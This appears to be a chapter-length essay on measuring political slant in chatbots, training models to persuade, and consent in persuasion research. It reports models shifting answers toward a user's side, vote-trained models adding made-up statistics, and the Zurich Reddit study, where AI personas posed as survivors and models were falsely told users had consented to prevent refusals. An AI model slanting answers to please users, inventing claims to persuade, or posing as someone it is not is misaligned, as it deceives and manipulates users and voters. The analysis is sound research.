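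A score near 100% can also hide serious failures, because Anthropic gives every pair equal weight. The test averages nine pairs per topic, so a model that failed every pair on abortion and immigration but passed all the others would still score about 98.7%. Anthropic suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by how much they matter to the public.

In the main analysis, a Claude model graded other Claude models, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed on 85% in a similar comparison. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models are more consistent than people. But graders can often agree by chance when most pairs pass. The six models passed about 90% of pairs on average, and two graders who each failed a random tenth of the pairs would agree 82% of the time.

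Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives, while Claude failed such pairs. A developer who used GPT-5 as the test judge might therefore miss a model that had learned to hedge for one side.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Grok and Llama doesn't isolate the effect of training. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's system prompt included an instruction to be even-handed. To measure what fine-tuning changed, a developer should test the model before and after fine-tuning with the same system prompt, or with none.

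### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI tested for political bias by varying the slant of its questions instead of asking for opposite essays. For each of 100 topics, it wrote five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. On parenthood, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?" The charged conservative version asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" against having children. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

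The grader looked for answers that expressed personal opinions, covered an issue lopsidedly, refused without justification, amplified the user's slant or dismissed the user's view. Older models had bias scores of 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

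These numbers also need a baseline, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The total combines different faults, so it does not show which side a model favors. OpenAI designed the evaluation both to test and to train its models, but once a developer has trained on such scores, they no longer provide an independent check. The grader also came from the same family as the newest models it graded.

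OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But this estimate covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations found that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, the overall rate of bias would still be about 0.01% even if ChatGPT slanted every answer to those requests.

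### Readers' ratings

In 2025, Westwood and colleagues measured slant more directly by having readers rate it in models' answers. The Washington Post built on that work for a test in June 2026. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026), published the same month, describes an analysis of six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek. The chatbots handled political questions very differently, and some showed clearer partisan slants than others.

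Readers can notice a condescending tone or a missing argument that a judge's instructions don't mention. But where they place the center depends on their own politics. If liberals rate an answer 0 on a scale from −3 (left) to +3 (right) and conservatives rate it −1.5, a panel with equal numbers of each gives an average of −0.75, while a panel that is 70% liberal gives −0.45. Reporting each side's ratings separately avoids this problem, as Stray and colleagues do when they measure approval.

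Ratings of single answers also miss any slant that shows only when two answers are compared. Readers can rate both answers in a pair, but this doubles the reading, and a developer comparing dozens of fine-tuned versions would need thousands of new ratings. A practical compromise is to use a model for most of the ratings and have people from both political sides rate a random sample.

### What refusals do to a score

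In October 2026, the design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American races. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) quotes the prompt, which told the models to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Each model answered three times per race, with web search turned on. The counts below are from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report.

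| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |

When the models picked a candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. These headline figures exclude refusals and other answers. Across all 1,437 answers per model, GPT picked the Democrat 75% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 66% of the time, which is how often someone who asked this question would have received those picks.

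Counting refusals as neutral can make a slant almost disappear. In a later run, Convovo turned off web search and put the candidates' names in the question. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. If a Democratic pick counts as −1, a Republican pick as +1 and a refusal as 0, Grok's average would be within 0.08 of zero even if it had picked the same party in all the other races.

Dropping refusals skews the average when a model refuses some people more than others. Timoneda tested for this with scripted users who were randomly assigned a political identity. They revealed it through small talk, then asked about a topic and pressed for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, so an average over its answers would mostly reflect what it told strongly conservative users. Timoneda also cites a study in which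 Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

Testers don't agree on what counts as a refusal either. Timoneda counts answers that discuss an issue without taking a position as refusals. Anthropic trains Claude to answer this way on abortion, so an answer that meets Anthropic's goal is a refusal in Timoneda's audit. Testers can avoid some of this confusion by separately reporting refusals, answers without a position, and stances for each group of users.

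### The Princeton audit

Most tests send questions from a blank account or through the developer interface. A person's ChatGPT account may contain years of conversations, which its memory feature uses to tailor new answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University test that measured the effect of this tailoring. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, just before the US midterm elections, researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races.

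Participants first told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of it from earlier conversations. A browser extension then sent questions from each person's account. Some were about the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race if the cost of living mattered most. Participants read every answer and could hide any part before sharing it.

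The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans). They received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

The researchers repeated each question to measure how much the answers vary by chance. For example, if the two answers with memory scored −1.0 and −1.5, and the two without it scored 0 and −0.5, an answer with memory would differ from one without it by 1.0 on average. But two answers with the same setting would already differ by 0.5, so only the other 0.5 would count as an effect of memory.

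In the audit, the corresponding effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It was largest for news questions. The number measures how much memory changed the slant of answers, including any shift toward the center, although the project describes it as more partisan slant in personalized answers.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own side, to the left for Democrats and to the right for Republicans. This shift is small, equivalent to about one answer in twelve moving by a full point while the rest stay the same. The evidence for it is weaker than for the overall effect of memory (p < 0.05 versus p < 0.001).

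Some individual answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. For a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was prescription drug prices, turning memory on changed the rating from −1.5 to 0, which moved the answer toward the user's side but also made it more neutral.

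The judges found two outright endorsements in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. A test that counted only endorsements would have missed nearly all of the shift. The researchers think the slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, since they found no substantial differences in sources or tone. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a passage from the audit reporting that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

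The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The participants were 160 people willing to install an extension, so they may not be typical users. Even with memory off, a model often still has access to the user's name and rough location. If those details also slant the answers, the audit underestimates the effect of personalization. Language models produced all the ratings, and because they compared four similar answers side by side, they may have detected differences that a reader would not.

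The audit also does not show what caused the shift. Rewards for agreeing with users could produce it, but so could the way ChatGPT retrieves memories, or a reasonable focus on issues the user has mentioned before. To separate these causes, a developer could give the same stored memories to the model versions from before and after fine-tuning and compare how far each version's answers shift.

### Averages that hide slant

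The answers in the Princeton audit moved in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so averaging over everyone could have hidden the shift. The table shows an extreme example with invented scores, where −3 is strongly left and +3 is strongly right.

| Model | Answer to a liberal | Answer to a conservative | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the user's side | −2 | +2 | 0 |

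The second model slants every answer, but its average score is the same as the balanced model's. A model that scores −2 on taxes and +2 on guns for every user also has the same average. A developer who measured only the average would miss both problems.

The usual alternative is to average how far each answer is from zero, ignoring direction. This gives 2 for the second model and 0 for the first, but random variation inflates the score. If a balanced model's ratings follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their average distance from zero is 0.8. Averaging four ratings for each combination of topic and user type before measuring the distance from zero reduces this false slant to 0.4, and more ratings reduce it further.

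Timoneda found this kind of difference between users in products that people use, after running 7,500 conversations with six AI systems on five topics. On abortion, GPT took each user's side, while Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with any user. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position regardless of the user. All of them agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of agreeing with users.

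A developer who compares only average positions before and after an update can also miss a change in how the model responds to different users. Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 still accommodated conservatives but no longer accommodated liberals. According to Timoneda, Grok's average position stayed flat.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

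OpenAI's evaluation found its models nearly objective on ordinary questions, and the Princeton audit found that ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate. In Convovo's test, however, an OpenAI model chose Democrats 97% of the time. These results can all be right, because Convovo forbade hedging and used the developer interface. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That objection is fair if the result is used to describe ChatGPT, but many other products run on the developer interface.

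A forced choice also shows how consistently a model leans toward one party, but not how strongly. A model that only slightly prefers one party's candidate in nearly every race will choose that party nearly every time. If the lean is normally distributed across races, choosing one party 97% of the time requires only that the average lean be about twice the standard deviation, so a small lean is enough when the standard deviation is small.

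Web search can also introduce slant. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the models' tilt in the Convovo test to the sources and topics they selected. According to Bot Mutiny, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. OpenAI left web search out of its evaluation, so a model could do well on it and still give slanted answers when it searches. Changing the political reward might not fix slant that comes from search results.

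Claude's results differ because the tests vary different things. Anthropic's test changes the request and tells the model almost nothing about the user, whereas Timoneda's changes the user and keeps the question the same. A model could treat opposite essay requests equally and still be more willing to take a position when the user is conservative. Similarly, the Qwen model that Phan and colleagues trained scored 98% on Anthropic's test but 61.5% on their consistency measure, which penalizes subtler differences in wording and framing.

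Even tests that ask for a model's own position can give conflicting results. Timoneda cites a 2026 study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. This may be because a referendum proposes a specific law, with costs and exceptions, while a questionnaire asks about general principles. Many people would also agree that the rich should pay more tax and then vote against a particular tax on them.

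## Rewarding a change in the reader's opinion

Most of the rewards described so far depend on what a text says, and a few, such as users' thumbs-up ratings, depend on whether people like it. A developer can also reward a model for what people believe after reading its answer, and this may favor very different texts. In this invented example, a reader rates their support for a carbon tax at 40 out of 100 and then gets one of three replies.

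| Reply | Stance | Support afterward | Reward for changed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, angry case for the tax | Strongly in favor | 40 | 0 |
| Two accurate figures about energy bills | Mildly in favor | 46 | 6 |
| One made-up figure about energy bills | Mildly in favor | 48 | 8 |

The angry reply earns the highest reward for supporting the tax, although it persuades nobody. If the model is rewarded for changing the reader's opinion instead, the reply with the made-up figure scores highest, because this reward depends only on the reader's second rating and not on how the model raised it. Persuasion isn't bad in itself, and a developer might use the same reward to train a model that talks people out of false beliefs.

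Opinion change is harder to measure than stance. People's answers drift from one survey to the next even when nobody has tried to persuade them, so researchers need a control group. If average support rises from 40 to 51 after persuasive conversations and from 40 to 42 after unrelated ones, the effect is 9 points. As with a reward for approval, a developer also needs a critic, here one that predicts the change in opinion.

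### A reward model for persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built such a critic in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, they had a text conversation with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. One position was that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

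Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The control group talked with a model about something unrelated to politics, such as cats or working from home. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

To train the critic, the researchers used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn and fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to predict, from each fragment, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and their ratings of the conversation, to prevent overfitting.

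In the later experiments, a chat model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the critic predicted would have the largest effect. This best-of-n sampling left the chat model's weights unchanged and kept each reply fairly close to the model's usual writing. Reinforcement learning against the same critic could produce much more persuasion or much more exploitation of the critic's errors.

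Two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, shifted opinion by 7.3 points without the critic. Selecting replies with the critic added 2.32 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the critic raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They take this as a sign that people with little computing power could build persuasive systems. A model that small can run on a laptop, but in this experiment it also needed a fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose its replies.

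For models that companies such as OpenAI and xAI had already fine-tuned for general use, the critic added only 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the critic has less to choose from. They also think their method understates what a persuasion critic can do, because all the candidates at a given turn came from the same instructions. The critic could not choose between, say, a reply that told a story and one that listed evidence.

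Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate successful conversations added 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers used about 9,000 conversations after which participants had changed their minds more than expected, given their earlier views and backgrounds. One possible reason for the result is that some of those participants would have changed their answers anyway, so chance partly determined which conversations were selected. The critic also learned from unsuccessful conversations.

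A company's general fine-tuning can affect persuasion more than this critic did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. By comparison, the researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computation adds 1.6 points. OpenAI has not published details of what it changed between the two versions.

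### The cost in accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. Two of the three changes in the table made models more persuasive, and both made them less accurate.

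| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the critic (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Using the newer GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The critic itself therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, making about one more claim in every 45 inaccurate. Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. The most persuasive of eight sets of instructions, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With the evidence instructions, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy with other instructions.

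Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that models persuade largely by supplying a lot of information. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. But the critic added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models, which would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The critic was probably also selecting for something else, such as more relevant claims or clearer arguments.

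The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. In the full data, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Scientific American that a model begins making up claims when it runs out of accurate evidence.

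If that is right, a developer could penalize false claims without making the model much less persuasive. The evidence is limited, because the instruction to invent facts barely changed the model's accuracy, so the test might have missed an effect of more frequent false claims. The penalty also would not stop a model from persuading people with only the facts that favor its side.

To estimate the effect of combining every advantage, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These shifted opinion by 15.9 points (26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start), compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims on average, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%), in the average conversation.

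### Personal details and lasting effects

Personalization mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers gave the models each participant's initial rating and reasons, fine-tuned them on conversations that included such details, and gave the critic the participant's age, education, party and other information. Across all three methods, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than 1 point.

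Personalization can help only if different people respond to different arguments. The small gain suggests that the same arguments mostly work on everyone, at least among those these models produced. A developer rewarding persuasion would therefore lose little by using a critic that knew nothing about the reader, though a gain of half a point could still matter to a campaign that reached millions of people.

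The researchers surveyed participants from the first experiment again a month later. Conversations with GPT-4o had originally shifted opinion by about 9 points. Of that effect, 36% remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another, or about 3 to 4 points. This was smaller than the immediate effect of a 200-word message by GPT-4o, which was 6.1 points.

This follow-up came before the researchers built the critic, so it does not show how long the critic's extra 2.32 points would last. The researchers trained the critic on ratings that people gave right after each conversation, so a reply that changes someone's mind for an hour would get the same reward as one that changes it for years. A developer could reward the one-month rating instead, but would have to wait a month for each round of data and would have no rating from anyone who didn't come back.

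### Training on simulated voters

A cheaper approach is to have a language model simulate the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to win votes from simulated voters. The reward still depended on the reader's response, but it was based on which text the voters chose rather than how far their opinions moved.

Each model read a real congressional candidate's biography and wrote two versions of a campaign statement, under instructions to stay faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 voters, each based on a short description. Each voter wrote some thoughts about the two statements and picked one. El and Zou's two sample descriptions are of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

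The basic method trained the model to imitate the statement that most voters picked, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. This amounts to best-of-two sampling followed by fine-tuning on the winners. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict each voter's written comments on the statements. Comments can show which part of a statement worked, which a single vote on the whole text cannot.

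El and Zou then had simulated voters choose between statements from the trained and untrained models, for 1,024 new candidates. The baseline is 50% of the vote, which an untrained model would get against itself.

| Model and method | Vote share against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation, before and after | Statements with populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
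| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, imitation | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

The paper's summary pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. Llama gained the 4.9 points of vote share, and its disinformation rose by 26.2%. The 22.3% figure is for Qwen and is a relative increase, from 5.7% of statements to 7.0%.

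To detect disinformation, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether a statement contained any number or statistic that was missing from the prompt. This test would flag a true statistic from elsewhere as disinformation and miss a false claim without a number, such as an invented endorsement. They checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers by hand and agreed with 18. An increase of 1.3 percentage points is about 13 of 1,024 statements, which could be due to chance for any one trained model.

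The result also depended on how the researchers described the voters. When they replaced the characters with bare demographic profiles, such as a 35-year-old rural woman with a high income, the trained models won by larger margins, but disinformation did not change on average. Populist language rose with both audiences, by 10% and 19% on average. In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", while the trained models had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

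Simulated voters are useful for studying how a reward changes a model, because researchers can run thousands of elections, change one feature of the audience and run them again. They are much weaker evidence about real elections. In this experiment, they chose between two descriptions of the same candidate rather than between rival candidates. They had no news coverage to check a claim against and no opponent to dispute it. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could penalize made-up facts, and that a simulated audience might prefer text in its own style.

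El and Zou tested one of their models on people, but only in a separate task, writing sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the 55.9% that simulated customers had given it. This is encouraging for the method, though only 38 people made those choices, and voters already have loyalties that shoppers for a watch case probably lack. When they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task through OpenAI's service, its safety checks rejected the job.

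### Persuading voters with instructions alone

A model can change people's minds without being rewarded for persuasion. Most of the effect in the British experiments came from instructions. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) also relied on instructions to study real elections. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. The conversations shifted support for the candidates more than traditional video advertisements typically do.

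In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a referee describes effects of 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale in an early draft about the United States, well below the roughly 9 points for policies in the British experiments. People had probably already heard a great deal about the US presidential candidates, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that voters are easier to persuade about less familiar candidates.

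Models arguing for right-wing candidates also made less accurate claims, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai say that this imbalance can arise even when models are explicitly told to be truthful. If a developer rewarded a model equally for persuading people toward either side, its readers could still get more false claims in favor of one side than the other.

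The risk depends partly on whether models are more persuasive than people. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that models might outdo even elite human persuaders because they can produce large amounts of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models now outdo expert persuaders, at least in written conversations.

### From a paid survey to ordinary life

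One objection to these experiments is that the participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that people could collect their fixed fee after two turns but stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently interested them. Weighting the sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education did not change the main results. The exact effect sizes may not hold for other people, but the researchers expect the comparisons between methods to hold. Earlier survey experiments found similar patterns in paid online workers and representative samples.

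People may also move a slider toward what the model argued without caring enough to act on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

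The versions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, where it gained 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. With so few combinations, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but they give no support for using one effect to predict the other.

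The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support a petition, but increased signing mostly among people who did. A critic trained on belief change would therefore give little reward for talking to existing supporters. A campaign that wanted signatures would need a critic trained on signatures. That critic might lead to a different drop in accuracy, since extra information did not increase signing.

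Few people choose to debate politics with a chatbot, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Hackenburg and colleagues call it a critical bottleneck, and cite preliminary work suggesting that it is hardest to get people to have the long, information-heavy conversations that persuade best. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that shifted their opinion by 10 points, the average opinion of all voters would move by only 0.1 points. The petition experiments don't resolve this, because their participants were also paid to talk.

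A popular assistant can find an audience more easily, since people already bring it questions. Requests for voting advice are rare, but a model trained to change opinions could also do so when someone asks about the news or a new tax. These answers would usually be shorter than the conversations in the experiments, and each would probably be less persuasive, but the same person might read hundreds of them in a year.

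It is unclear how those effects would add up. The experiments measured the effect of one or two conversations in which nobody argued for the other side, and more than half of that effect was gone after a month. Regular use could renew the effect before it faded, or people could learn to discount a model that always favors the same side. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant they already use, and survey them for months without steering them toward politics.

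## Consent and disclosure

University researchers would need people's consent to give them differently trained assistants for months and track their politics. A company could influence its users just as much by releasing two versions of its assistant as an ordinary product test, and those users will usually have agreed to nothing more specific than its terms of service.

In research ethics, consent is informed if people know what will happen to them and the risks, can refuse without penalty, and can withdraw later. Rewards for sentiment and stance affect several groups of people, only some of whom can realistically consent.

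### Whose agreement matters

Critic models learn from other people's writing and ratings. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI has an agreement to train on Reddit's content and has used posts from the debate forum r/changemyview to test how persuasive its models were. The people who wrote those posts had accepted Reddit's terms, but few can have expected their posts to be used this way.

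Their consent would have to cover the purpose as well as the data, because the same ratings of how insulting a comment is can train a model to stop insulting people or, with the sign reversed, to insult them more. A developer can explain the purpose to paid raters before they start, but asking the people who wrote millions of old posts is impractical. Withdrawal is hard too, since a trained critic blends everyone's ratings, and properly removing one person's influence means retraining it. The British persuasion critic learned from tens of thousands of conversations, so a participant who withdrew would have protected their own data without noticeably affecting what the critic rewarded.

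Participants in persuasion studies are the easiest people to ask for consent. They may behave differently if they know about the experiment, but researchers can tell them they will discuss politics with an AI that may argue for a position, without revealing the position or the expected result. Afterward, researchers can explain the rest and correct any false claims the AI made. Skipping this step would be serious because, in one British experiment, more than a third of the shift in opinion remained a month later.

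Users can consent to a deliberately slanted model only if they know which way it leans, on what subjects and roughly how much. They also need a way to avoid the slant, such as a setting that turns it off or a comparable assistant without it. A company can offer all of this to customers who choose the product themselves. This works less well for employees whose firm chose the assistant, and it doesn't work for people who read a news summary without knowing that a model wrote it.

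A model also affects people who never use it. Suppose 30% of the voters in a referendum use an assistant, and it switches 2 in every 100 of them from "no" to "yes". The "yes" share rises by 0.6 points and the gap between the sides moves by 1.2 points, enough to decide a close vote. The result also binds the 70% who didn't use the assistant. Nobody can collect individual consent from a whole electorate, and requiring it would give every voter a veto. Newspapers and campaigners don't need individual consent either, but they must follow general rules, such as labelling political advertising. For the wider public, consent can only mean a collective decision about what AI developers may do.

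### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta", which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI models to write replies there without telling anyone on the forum. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments.

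The researchers' draft paper describes three versions of the system. The first received only the post it was replying to, and 17% of its replies succeeded. The second also received the post author's probable age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts, and 18% of its replies succeeded. The third, which the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas, succeeded only 9% of the time. As in the British experiments, personal details added very little and imitating successful arguments did not help much.

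iAfrica reports that, according to the draft, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. This is weak evidence that models argue better than people, because the human comments probably included many brief or careless ones, while the models wrote a full argument every time. Some of the AI comments also relied on made-up experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the models' personas included a trauma counselor, a sexual assault survivor, and a Black man who disagreed with Black Lives Matter. Readers who awarded a delta may have been persuaded more by the supposed experience than by the argument.

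iAfrica reports that the researchers also falsely told the models that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data. Chat models sometimes refuse to help deceive people, so the researchers presumably included the false statement to prevent refusals.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. In April 2025 they told their members about it and filed a complaint with the university. They objected to the false identities, the profiling of individual members, and the breach of a forum rule against undisclosed AI comments. They also said the researchers had switched to personalized arguments without asking the ethics committee to review the change.

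According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that committee had called the original plan "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

The researchers replied that the committee had approved their work and that it could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. They also argued that a realistic test required people not to know about it. This argument has some merit, since a person who wanted to manipulate the forum would not announce it either. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting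 on anyone who hadn't agreed. An offline test can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind, but it can compare the quality of arguments without requiring anybody to pose as a rape survivor.

The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the study, citing its value to society. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with the affected communities beforehand. The members whose opinions had been targeted received an explanation only because the moderators wrote one.

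Facebook's emotional contagion study is the usual comparison. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people, hiding some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) that seeing fewer positive posts lowered the share of positive words in people's own posts by about 0.1 percentage points. They treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal's editors expressed concern that the study might not have fully met the principles of obtaining consent and letting participants opt out.

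Facebook hid genuine posts on its own platform, whereas the Zurich team added fictional people to a platform run by someone else. A company that fine-tunes its own assistant for cheerfulness or political stance is in Facebook's position, because it is changing its own product for people who clicked to accept its terms, and the effect on each person may be too small to notice. Some defenders of the 2012 study correctly pointed out that Facebook adjusted its feeds all the time without anyone objecting, but that could equally be a reason to ask more questions about the ordinary adjustments.

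### Is disclosure enough?

The case for relying on disclosure rests on an analogy with other sources of opinion. Someone who buys a socialist newspaper knows its politics, and nobody thinks the paper needs the reader's signed consent. Similarly, if an AI company says openly that its assistant favors lower taxes, people who dislike that can go elsewhere, and the company remains free to publish what it likes.

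In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, written for the free-market think tank, Purnell and Thierer (2026) argue that users don't need the government to make companies disclose anything. They compare language models with video games, which are allowed to promote political values without a warning on the box. They say people can make an informed choice because reviewers tell buyers about a game's politics, and researchers and journalists test chatbots for slant.

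This argument is convincing for a large, consistent slant in a popular product, but less so for the kind of slant that careful testing has found. The Princeton team had to repeat every question from many people's accounts to detect the small shift that ChatGPT's memory caused. No ordinary user could have noticed it, and the next update may have changed it. An assistant's answers also depend on who is asking, whereas a game has the same story for every player.

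Disclosure also may not weaken the influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some readers were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved. A label reading *trained to favor this policy* might put readers more on guard than one reading only *written by AI*, but someone should test that before relying on such a label to protect readers.

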